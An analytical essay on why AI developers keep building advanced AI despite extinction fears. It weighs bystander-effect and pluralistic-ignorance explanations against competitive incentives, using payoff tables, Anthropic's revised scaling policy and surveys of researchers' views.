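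### Whether the groups were wrong

In his blog post *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*, Schubert (2022) noted that people have cited the bystander effect to explain why there isn't more investment in reducing the risks of advanced AI. He asked how much we should worry about such effects. Grace thinks part of the answer depends on whether the smoke study found a bias at all.

The study shows that groups and individuals behave differently, but this alone doesn't show which of them is making the mistake. There was no fire, so the groups that sat still were right that the smoke was harmless, and Grace thinks they deserve some benefit of the doubt for that. Perhaps people are too jumpy when alone, and company corrects this. She is quite unconcerned about the students who sat with two actors, because people normally treat the calm of others as information and it was reasonable for these students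 to defer to it. That leaves the groups without actors as the interesting case.

A group may also have better reason to stay calm than an individual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student initially sees a 10% chance of fire, and that each honest and independent impression of "it looks like steam" halves the odds. One such impression lowers the chance to about 5%, and three lower it to about 1.4%. If sitting through a real fire is 50 times as bad as making a needless report, reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of fire is above 2%. A lone student should therefore report the smoke, while a group of three should not.

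That defence of the groups requires two conditions that the smoke study doesn't meet. First, the three impressions have to be independent. If two students are calm only because the third looks calm, the group has only one independent impression and should be as worried as a person alone. Second, the harm from a fire has to be fairly small. If being caught in a fire is a thousand times as bad as a pointless walk down the corridor, which seems nearer the truth, any chance of fire above 0.1% justifies a report, and the group should have sent someone.

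Students who reported the smoke without being sure of a fire reasoned roughly like this. Those who stayed weren't vindicated by the fact that the smoke was harmless, because the experimenters had arranged that and the students couldn't know it. So the naive groups probably did underreact, though the experiment proves less about groups in general than writers on AI tend to assume.

Latané and Darley had considered a related possibility, that company makes people braver. They rejected it because the silent students had said there was no fire, not that they felt able to face one. Grace is less sure, because wanting to be fearless might affect how a person interprets smoke.

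Outside the laboratory, she finds signs of social pressure both for and against caution. People often warn against starting a panic, which would be odd if groups were always too calm. When she asked her Twitter followers whether they more often feared being judged for taking a precaution or for not taking one, more chose the first, but a decent share chose the second. She guesses that society does more about AI and climate change than it would if each person had to think about them alone.

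### Fear, or standing out

Even if groups do underreact, they may not be hiding fear in particular. Grace uses *fear shame* for the idea that people hold back because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. It seemed plausible to her at first, partly because she felt embarrassed wearing a heavy-duty respirator during the pandemic when nobody else wore one. Then she listed other things that feel hard in much the same way, such as wearing a cape in public or correcting a professor's equation in front of a class. She imagines it would also be hard to get up from a questionnaire because hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. None of these would make a person look frightened. She therefore prefers a broader word, *groupstruck*, for anyone hampered by being observed.

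One explanation Grace considers is that leaving a group implicitly asks the others to follow. If they don't, everyone sees the person's bid to lead fail. A student who announces "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person" admits to being fearful but no longer asks anyone to come along. Saying this should make leaving harder if the obstacle is fear shame, but easier if it is the implied request. Grace's intuition is that it would be easier, but she doesn't report an experiment that tests this.

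Neither idea explains the seizure study, where people held back from helping even though the other listeners couldn't see them. Grace acknowledges this problem and is reluctant to accept two separate theories for such similar results.

Grace also notes that many people advertise their fears, often on thin evidence. Once a worry belongs to a recognised group, its members gain approval by voicing it and care little about mockery from outside. Some time after the first few people leave the building, there may be one crowd in the car park and another indoors, each pleased with itself. Someone worried about AI who joins an existing movement is in a very different position from the first student to stand up. Grace suggests that by the time writers are urging people to overcome their embarrassment, those writers may already be leading a crowd that others can join comfortably, if they don't mind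 being seen as the sort of person who belongs to it.

### What to do instead of waiting

Grace proposes sixteen remedies, many of them based on how real alarms work. A company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, who would follow an analysis of each project's safety and have the authority to tell people to stop a project. Policies are easier to make long before any particular emergency. A dean who has already required students to leave whenever the alarm rings doesn't have to look frightened each time. People can likewise say in advance what would make them act, which at least lets them notice if they later change that threshold.

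Other remedies make the first step smaller. If an auditorium of people were divided into a hundred rooms of five, some of the rooms would probably empty, and people in the other rooms might leave when they saw this. The smoke study gives this only modest support, since five of its eight groups of three naive subjects didn't report the smoke. But the other three groups did, and if the silent groups had been able to see that, they might have acted too. Grace recommends discussing a worry with one person and then a small group before raising it with a whole room. She also recommends publishing evidence that a cautious person can cite.

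Grace says that anyone who thinks alarms are important should try to build one. That would mean choosing measurable benchmarks before social pressure sets in, and getting respected bodies to agree beforehand on what the benchmarks mean and which precautions should follow. A university could also order all its researchers to pause their work occasionally and spend some time on AI risk. Grace sees no reason to expect an authority's timing to be better than anyone else's, though it might still be an improvement if people are consistently too relaxed. Any such alarm would also have to teach people how to respond, because, as one reader noted, most people have no memories or habits to draw on as they do with fire.

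Grace and Yudkowsky give individuals similar advice. Both tell people to suspect that their calm comes partly from those around them, and neither wants anyone to wait for a signal. They disagree about what someone should do who has corrected for this and still finds the evidence for danger thin. Yudkowsky argues that this person should act anyway, because the evidence will probably never look much clearer. Grace tells the same person not to start working on AI safety merely because no alarm will ever ring. She says they should keep reading the signs, lean towards more concern to offset the bias, and make it easier for others to speak by voicing their own awkward worries and not laughing at anyone else's.

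Grace's advice is safe only if the signs become clear while there is still time to respond, and she doesn't claim that they will. In a footnote, she says she is more worried about AI than most people are, and suspects that a society moving at its own pace will act too late. She might prefer not to wait for society to act, but she holds that view because of her beliefs about AI, and she doesn't think the fire alarm argument adds any support for it.

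## The view that incentives, not embarrassment, keep AI development going

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about how people come to voice a worry, but both treat voicing it as a large part of the difficulty. On a third view, the companies building advanced AI could all admit the danger, agree on its size and still carry on, because they are in a *social dilemma*, in which each does best by continuing even though all would be better off if all stopped.

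The students in the smoke study had no comparable incentive to stay. A student who stayed completed a few more lines of a questionnaire and avoided a possibly awkward moment. If the smoke did mean fire, he could save himself by leaving, whatever the other two did. A *frontier developer*, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, gains revenue and a leading position by continuing. Stopping also would not protect it, because if a rival builds a system that nobody can control, the company that stopped is in as much danger as the rival.

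### AI as a coordination problem

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, separates the technical problem of controlling AI from the political problem of coordinating the people who build it. He argues that if people could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't strictly need to solve the technical problem, because they could agree not to run dangerous experiments anywhere. But companies and countries have their own objectives, and he thinks these self-interests, together with psychological and cultural factors, are driving a race.

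He describes the risk as an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who profit. He draws comparisons with fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

The comparison is imperfect because a drug company's executives didn't have to take the drug, whereas an AI company's executives would die with everyone else in an extinction. Even the risk to their own lives may not stop them. The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Facing AI extinction*, suggests that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of killing everyone. A person who took that bet could understand the danger and feel no embarrassment about discussing it.

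Krueger offers no data on how many people would take it, and he doesn't think greed is the main reason researchers are calm. He blames the field's history. By 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. He had assumed they must have good reasons not to worry, which is much closer to the students' experience than to a race for profit.

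### An example with five developers

Suppose five developers are training advanced AI. If all five continue, the chance of a disaster is 10%, and each one that stops lowers it by 2 percentage points. A developer loses 10 units by stopping, and each developer would lose 300 in a disaster. The numbers are invented, and a unit can be anything the developers care about.

A developer that stops alone reduces its expected loss from disaster by 2% of 300, which is 6, and pays 10 to do so. It therefore continues. The same holds however many of the others stop:

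| Other developers that stop | Expected loss if it continues | Expected loss if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 34 |
| 1 | 24 | 28 |
| 2 | 18 | 22 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |

Each developer always loses 4 less by continuing than by stopping. Yet each expects to lose 30 if all five continue and loses only 10 if all five stop. Each decision to stop is worth 6 to each of the five, or 30 in total, but the developer that stops loses 10 and receives only its own 6. People outside the five companies would benefit too, but the table doesn't include them.

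All five developers already know the odds, so learning that the others know them too doesn't change any number in the table. In the waiting room, a worried student who stayed only because he was afraid of looking foolish would be free to leave once he learned that the others were worried too. Embarrassment could also make up some of the developers' 10 units, but removing it would make a developer stop only if it accounted for more than 4 of them.

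The example assumes that each developer that stops makes the world a little safer. Suppose instead that the risk stays at 10% until the last one stops, and then disappears. A developer that stops alone now achieves nothing, but once four have stopped, the fifth gains 30 and loses 10 by stopping, and none of the five has a reason to start again. Each developer needs only to be confident that all the others will stop. Common knowledge would help if it covered one another's intentions as well as the danger. In the original example this confidence isn't enough, because a developer that expects the other four to stop is still better off by 4 if it continues, so an agreement would need penalties.

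### What continuing is worth

The commercial rewards for continuing AI development grew in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The price range for its November share offering valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026).

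The offering raised $81 billion, the most ever. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that the shares were 45% above their listing price in early December, after initially falling below it. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion.

A developer that stopped training new models could keep selling its old ones, so it wouldn't lose all this income at once, but it might lose it quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That figure somewhat overstates the cost of a pause, because many customers who move to a company's newest model would presumably keep using an older one if there were no new one.

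OpenAI's autumn results also suggest that releasing no new model could be expensive, since even a disappointing release may have stalled the company's growth within two months. Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but a later model, GPT-6.2, had a mixed reception. By the end of November its annualised revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. One of the Journal's sources said this was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. However, the figures cover only one company over a short period and come from unnamed sources.

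Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. The two companies count some sales through cloud providers differently, so the gap between their revenues is less certain than it looks.

Developers have also promised to spend money they haven't earned yet. Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion of it due within a year of the end of September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Many of these contracts oblige it to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it. But Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of its prospectus. It could therefore cover a year of these payments from savings, so a short pause wouldn't bankrupt it, though a long one might.

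These figures show that developers have a strong motive to continue, but not that this motive is why they continue, since someone with a lot to gain may also be embarrassed or unconvinced.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic has explained why it won't promise to stop AI development alone. In 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

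In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that a collective action problem drove the change. The overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

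This argument goes further than the five-developer example, in which stopping alone reduces the danger but costs the developer too much. Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe, in which case even a developer that cared nothing for money should continue. The argument is also very convenient for Anthropic, and any company that wanted to escape an expensive promise could make the same argument.

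Williams and Freund largely accept the argument, but they think it should lead Anthropic to campaign harder for regulation than it appears to. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to address the shared problem. The table leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the other four developers' choices are fixed. A developer that could persuade even one rival to stop with it would give up 10 and gain 12.

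The old pledge was weaker than many readers had supposed. A footnote in later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals didn't match them, and under the new policy it starts from looser ones that it will tighten if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections already in place.

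When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy, it gave three reasons why the old version had run into trouble. Two were that the strictest requirements would be very hard to meet alone and that the political climate was hostile to regulation. The third has little to do with incentives. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a capability threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. This plan resembles Grace's proposal to build an alarm by choosing benchmarks in advance.

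Anthropic's models came near some thresholds without definitely passing them. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic says it applied the relevant safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. This supports Yudkowsky's prediction that people would always be able to argue about the signs.

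Anthropic still says it will delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could greatly accelerate top-level research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and it would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

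In its October prospectus, Anthropic similarly warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't have similar constraints. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage to use AI to improve AI.

### Are developers really better off continuing?

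One objection is that a disaster would harm developers too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. It seems odd to say that a man who believes this is serving his own interests by developing AI.

The five-developer example already counts the harm to the developers, so their exposure alone doesn't overturn its conclusion, but the size of the loss and the probability of disaster both matter. With the other numbers unchanged, a developer would stop alone if it stood to lose more than 500 units in a disaster, because 2% of that loss exceeds the 10 units it would give up by stopping. If the loss were between 100 and 500 units, all five would gain by stopping together, but none would stop alone. If instead the total risk were 25% and each developer accounted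 for a fifth of it, a self-interested developer would stop alone, because it would reduce its expected loss by 15 units and give up only 10. Stopping alone becomes worthwhile at a total risk of about 17%, which is within Amodei's range.

His estimate covers any way AI might destroy humanity, so it can't simply be put into the example. The calculation also assumes that when one company stops, its share of the danger goes away. If rivals hire its researchers and take over its customers, much of that share remains. Someone who expects this could think they have a 25% chance of dying and still see no point in stopping alone.

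Anthropic's leaders also can't easily claim that shareholders leave them no choice. Mowshowitz explains that one special share gives the founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They could accept lower profits, although this wouldn't slow their competitors.

Developers sometimes give up money, so profit doesn't settle every decision. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Some developers also paused training or shelved releases that year. But Anthropic could keep its own models out of autonomous weapons without any rival's help, whereas no developer can end the risk from advanced AI alone. A company might be willing to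 lose money to restrict how its own models are used and still think it hopeless to try to end the wider risk.

Money and social influence may also work together, which would complicate the incentive view. Bengio says that because future risks are so uncertain, a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution. They would resemble the students who decided that the smoke was steam, except that they would also have a financial reason to believe it. Profit might also give a frightened person an excuse to stay silent. Like the free beer in Grace's car park, a good salary lets an engineer act without saying whether he is afraid, though here the act is staying at work. His employer can use the argument that "our rivals would build it anyway" in the same way.

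### What would tell the two explanations apart

Psychologists could rerun the smoke study and pay some students for each page of the questionnaire they complete. If well-paid students stay in the room even when alone, pay can cause inaction without an audience. If pay mainly gives students an excuse not to report the smoke, it should reduce reporting much more in groups than among students who are alone.

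Separating the effects of embarrassment and incentives on AI developers would require one to change while the other stayed the same. Suppose the danger became common knowledge but competitive incentives did not change. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle to stopping, some developers should stop without waiting for their rivals. If incentives had been, developers would express concern and carry on, as Anthropic, which warns openly of catastrophe, already does. But Anthropic is only one company, and its founders were worried about AI safety, so it is weak evidence about the others.

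If governments ordered every developer to stop, all of them might comply with relief, but this would not show whether incentives or embarrassment had kept them going. The order would change their incentives, but it would also remove the embarrassment, as Grace said of compulsory fire drills. A better test would be a rise in the cost of continuing for an unrelated reason, such as a tax on computing introduced to raise money. If development then slowed a lot, that would show that developers are sensitive to cost, whatever they feel about speaking up.

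Another test is to compare AI company employees with academics and retired researchers who have seen the same evidence but have no financial stake in AI. If money explains the inaction, the academics and retirees should be much more willing to call for a halt. If embarrassment explains it, they should hold back too, as long as they still care what their colleagues think. Worried people probably avoid working for AI companies, so the comparison would need to account for that.

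Anthropic's remaining commitments could also help show whether competition or profit keeps it developing AI. A company with a clear lead still earns more by continuing, but it can slow down without a rival immediately overtaking it. If Anthropic gained such a lead and then delayed, that would support its claim that competition had kept it from slowing down. If it went ahead without the strong safety argument it has promised, profit or disbelief in the danger would be a better explanation. This test may never happen, because no leading developer has stayed ahead for long, and Anthropic itself would judge whether it had a lead.

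## Whether people in AI hide their concern

An AI researcher who seems untroubled by the danger of AGI might be frightened but keep quiet because he expects colleagues to think less of him. He might have worried once and stopped because people he respects didn't seem worried. Or he might have studied the arguments and found them weak. Yudkowsky's essay relies mainly on the first explanation, though the smoke study's interviews fit the second better. The third hardly applied in the waiting room, where nobody had much evidence to consider, but it is a real possibility among people who work on AI for a living.

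These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Own view in an anonymous survey | Guess about colleagues | After colleagues voice concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fear | Worried | Thinks they are calmer than they are | Speaks up, but sees the danger as before |
| Reassured by others | Calm | Thinks they are calm | Starts to think the danger is greater |
| Considered disagreement | Calm, and can say why | Roughly right | Changes little |

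A survey alone can't always distinguish the last two. Suppose everyone on a team has stopped worrying because the others looked calm. Each now correctly guesses that the rest are calm. Their answers would be the same if each had stopped worrying after weighing the arguments independently.

### How hesitating witnesses mislead each other

In *Pluralistic Ignorance in the Bystander Effect*, Rendsvig uses dynamic epistemic logic to work out how a group could reassure itself in this way. This branch of logic tracks what people believe, including what they believe about one another's beliefs, as events unfold. In his model, three witnesses who can see each other come across a possible accident. Each can intervene, observe the others or walk away. The process ends when somebody intervenes or everybody has walked away.

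In outline, it goes wrong like this:

1. Each witness thinks there has probably been an accident but would like to be surer, so he watches the others before acting.
2. He watches discreetly, to avoid showing his uncertainty. From outside, this looks like a decision to do nothing, and each witness takes the others to have made that decision.
3. A decent person would do nothing only if he thought nothing was wrong. Each witness concludes that the others see no accident.
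4. He trusts their supposed judgement over his own first impression, changes his mind and walks away.

All three witnesses were right at the start. Each then wrongly assumed that the others would act if they were in doubt, but the others were making the same assumption. Rendsvig gives the example of a company board whose directors all privately think the strategy is failing. They wait for somebody to object, and each takes the others' silence as approval.

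He compares these "Hesitators" with "First Responders", who intervene whenever they believe there has been an accident, and with apathetic "City Dwellers". He concludes that only the Hesitators behave roughly like the people in the experiments. First Responders, for instance, would be just as likely to intervene in a group as alone.

Rendsvig deliberately leaves out people who stay silent to avoid embarrassment, although step 2 still involves a little embarrassment because the witnesses don't want to look unsure. The process is also fragile, because if one witness says "I'm only waiting to see what you two think", the others can no longer mistake his watching for a judgement that all is well. AI researchers have had many more chances to say this than the students had.

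### A model of the fear of disapproval

Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, model the fear of embarrassment instead. Suppose someone thinks that each onlooker has a probability *r* of disapproving if he acts. If *n* people could disapprove, the group formula from the smoke study gives the chance that at least one of them does:

*s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

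If he acts, he gains *B* in pride when nobody disapproves and loses *H* in embarrassment when anybody does. Doing nothing is worth zero. If *s* is the chance that anybody disapproves, he acts when *B*(1 − *s*) − *Hs* is above zero, or equivalently when *s* is below 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* = *H*/*B* is the strength of embarrassment relative to pride.

Experiments with money suggest that people on average weigh losses about 1.5 to 2.5 times as heavily as gains. Someone with an *x* of 2 acts only if the chance of disapproval is below a third. If he thinks each onlooker has a 12% chance of disapproving, he will act in front of three people, where the chance that at least one disapproves is 32%, but not in front of four, where it is 40%.

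In this model, nobody changes their mind about whether help is needed. Even if all the onlookers agree that acting is appropriate, they will still act less often in larger groups. If everyone also had the same *x*, they would all act in groups up to a certain size, and nobody would act in larger ones. No experiment in Ng and Clifton's collection shows such a sudden drop, so they let *x* vary between people, which makes the decline gradual.

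Applied to the smoke study, the model predicts that a student alone will always report the smoke, because nobody is there to disapprove of him, but a quarter of the lone students did not report it. For students in threes, the earlier calculation gave each one about a 14% chance of reporting. With Ng and Clifton's standard spread of *x* (an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5), the model gives the same figure if each student thought either companion had about a 23% chance of disapproving. That 23% is believable, but nobody measured it. Fear of looking foolish could therefore have produced the result by itself, but the model doesn't show that it did.

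Ng and Clifton then let people in the simulations learn from experience. Those who meet disapproval grow warier until they stop acting, and then learn only by watching others. In the smallest groups, people come to see acting as safe. Once groups exceed a certain size, somewhere between three and six people, the typical person ends up thinking that acting is riskier than they did at the start. This is one way a profession could become quiet about a danger, if people who raise it early are ridiculed.

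The evidence for the model is weaker than the paper's claim of validation suggests. Ng and Clifton collected 42 studies, but most had tested only two or three group sizes, too few to fit a curve. Instead, they drew plausible curves over three larger data sets. The model matched restaurant tips and donations quite well and replies to emailed requests badly. The version with learning matched the data less well than the simple one. Ng and Clifton accept that diffusion of responsibility would explain many of the same results. They designed the model for situations that aren't dangerous, although they include smoke-filled rooms in their data.

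If the model is roughly right about AI, public statements of concern should make people much more willing to speak up. If such statements lowered the chance that any one colleague disapproves from 12% to 5%, the person with an *x* of 2 would speak in front of seven people instead of three. But the model leaves out money and time, so it is little help in predicting whether a company would give up revenue once its staff were talking freely.

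### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys that Yudkowsky and Bensinger cited, has since surveyed researchers about their own views again. It collected answers for this fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake.

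One question was about the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes this wording and puts the same question to chatbots. The researchers' median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

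So about half of those who replied do not think the danger is negligible, but they did not agree that AI development should slow down. When asked which worldwide pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since 51% gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance and only 34% preferred a slower pace, at least 17% of researchers gave it such a chance and did not prefer slowing down, assuming that similar people answered both questions. These researchers can't be hiding a wish to slow down, because they didn't express one when asked.

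Their worry may also not be very vivid. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. Someone can put the risk at 10% when a survey asks for a number and still think mostly about other problems, such as deepfakes. One reader of Bensinger's post raised a similar doubt about the 2022 survey.

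Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take part in an earlier round because many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. The organisers think it probably also under-represents researchers at frontier developers, who publish less than they used to and whose private views matter most here.

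Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, went further into why people are calm. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got answers from 111, two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
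| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

The first two figures overlap, so at least a fifth of respondents thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. Counting them as either secretly worried or sincerely calm would be wrong.

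Many people accepted the other statements, which are reasons for calm. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated.

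His own results make this doubtful. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. He gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of which warned about technology, and opinions barely changed. A passage that takes under five minutes to read is a weak test, but it should have had some effect if people were calm only because they hadn't heard the arguments.

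None of this rules out colleagues reassuring one another. Someone may never have looked into the subject because nobody around him thought it worth his time, and might still have a ready answer to a survey question about it. Krueger similarly trusted other researchers' calm at first.

More recent surveys show plenty of concern, but their methods differ too much to establish a trend. *Cybernews* polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, and 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Still, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

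In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if business went on as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low bar. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and normally see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Comparing the first answers with the last could show whether experts become more worried when they learn what their peers think.

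### Concern in public

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists, including Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". After that, a researcher who mentioned extinction could point to some of the most respected people in the field, much as Grace had recommended. But the signers did not commit to slowing down, and they could still believe that their own companies should keep developing AI.

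In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter makes it harder to compare the industry to a room full of people hiding their fear from one another, because anyone working there could see how many had signed. The number of signatures doesn't show what the other employees thought. Some may have disagreed with the letter, and others may have been afraid to sign.

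Two months later Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused executives of choosing their words in the press to sound sensible, and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately," as International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

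Coxon's account is direct testimony of hidden fear, though it comes from one man. It describes executives who hide their fear from the public but admit it to colleagues, whereas the students in the waiting room kept calm faces in front of each other. If Coxon is right, insiders know that their colleagues are afraid, and the people misled are outsiders, such as voters and politicians.

He also described the two companies differently. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but felt locked in a race. His account of OpenAI is closer to sincere calm, and his account of Anthropic is the incentive explanation.

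Others spoke up within days. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) credits Coxon with prompting several people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to sound the alarm.

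The sequence looks like a chain in Granovetter's threshold model. It would be stronger evidence of hidden fear if the people who followed Coxon had been silent before, or had jobs unconnected with safety. Hubinger, though, works on alignment, and alignment researchers are the people in AI least likely to wait for others to speak before voicing concern.

The same problem affects a series of filmed interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released after Coxon's resignation. Twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took part. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that the twelve are not representative.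 It found them through its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented.

Nanda's reason for staying doesn't fit any of the three explanations of calm. He is openly worried, and he says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. An outsider who saw only that he goes to work each morning might think he was behaving like the students who kept filling in the questionnaire.

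### Can silence still explain inaction?

People in AI have discussed its dangers openly, so fear of mentioning them probably isn't why development continues. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace that September, but OpenAI still released another model in the autumn. This is what we would expect if incentives, rather than embarrassment, were the main obstacle to stopping.

A narrower version of the silence explanation survives. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024), which models mathematically how such misreadings arise, concludes that pluralistic ignorance can't exist where people can readily observe one another's inner states. Public letters show that many AI employees are worried, but less about what measures they would accept. An engineer may know that half his team fears extinction and still wrongly think he is the only one who would support a halt even if it cost him his bonus.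 The LessWrong commenter who thought that nobody dared to propose measures to match their stated fears had this kind of silence in mind.

Irving told Reuters that companies overestimate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. If many of his former colleagues privately agree, embarrassment or deference may still be part of the reason companies continue, even though the companies attribute it to competition. If few agree, then few are hiding that view.

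### Asking people about their colleagues

Psychologists detect pluralistic ignorance by asking people what they think and what they suppose others think. In a well-known 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked university students how comfortable they were with heavy drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. According to Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, although actual levels of comfort were similar. They couldn't all be less comfortable than average, so they had misjudged one another.

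The misjudgement also changed what some of them believed. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) reports that between September and December the men's private attitudes tended to move towards the norm they had wrongly attributed to everyone else, while the women's did not. People who hide their discomfort can therefore stop feeling it, and a survey taken after that may not detect any hidden discomfort. A researcher who is privately alarmed in his first month at an AI company might be sincerely relaxed by his second year.

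The same method works for climate opinion. A pollster can ask people whether they support a carbon tax and what share of the public they think supports one. If most people support it but guess that most others don't, they are misreading each other. Without both answers, the bystander effect is only a plausible explanation. An LSE blog post uses it to explain inaction on global warming, citing the fear of looking stupid and the calm of others, but includes no measurements of either. One reader replied that the real cause was the billions of dollars spent on persuading people that there was no problem, and the post contains no evidence that could show which explanation is right.

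The AI survey results above cover researchers' own views, but not what they think their colleagues believe. A study that could separate the explanations would have to include staff at frontier developers, and an outside body would have to run it so that employers never saw individual answers. That body would ask each person to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and to guess the median answer among colleagues. It would then show a random half of them the true results and question everyone again some weeks later.

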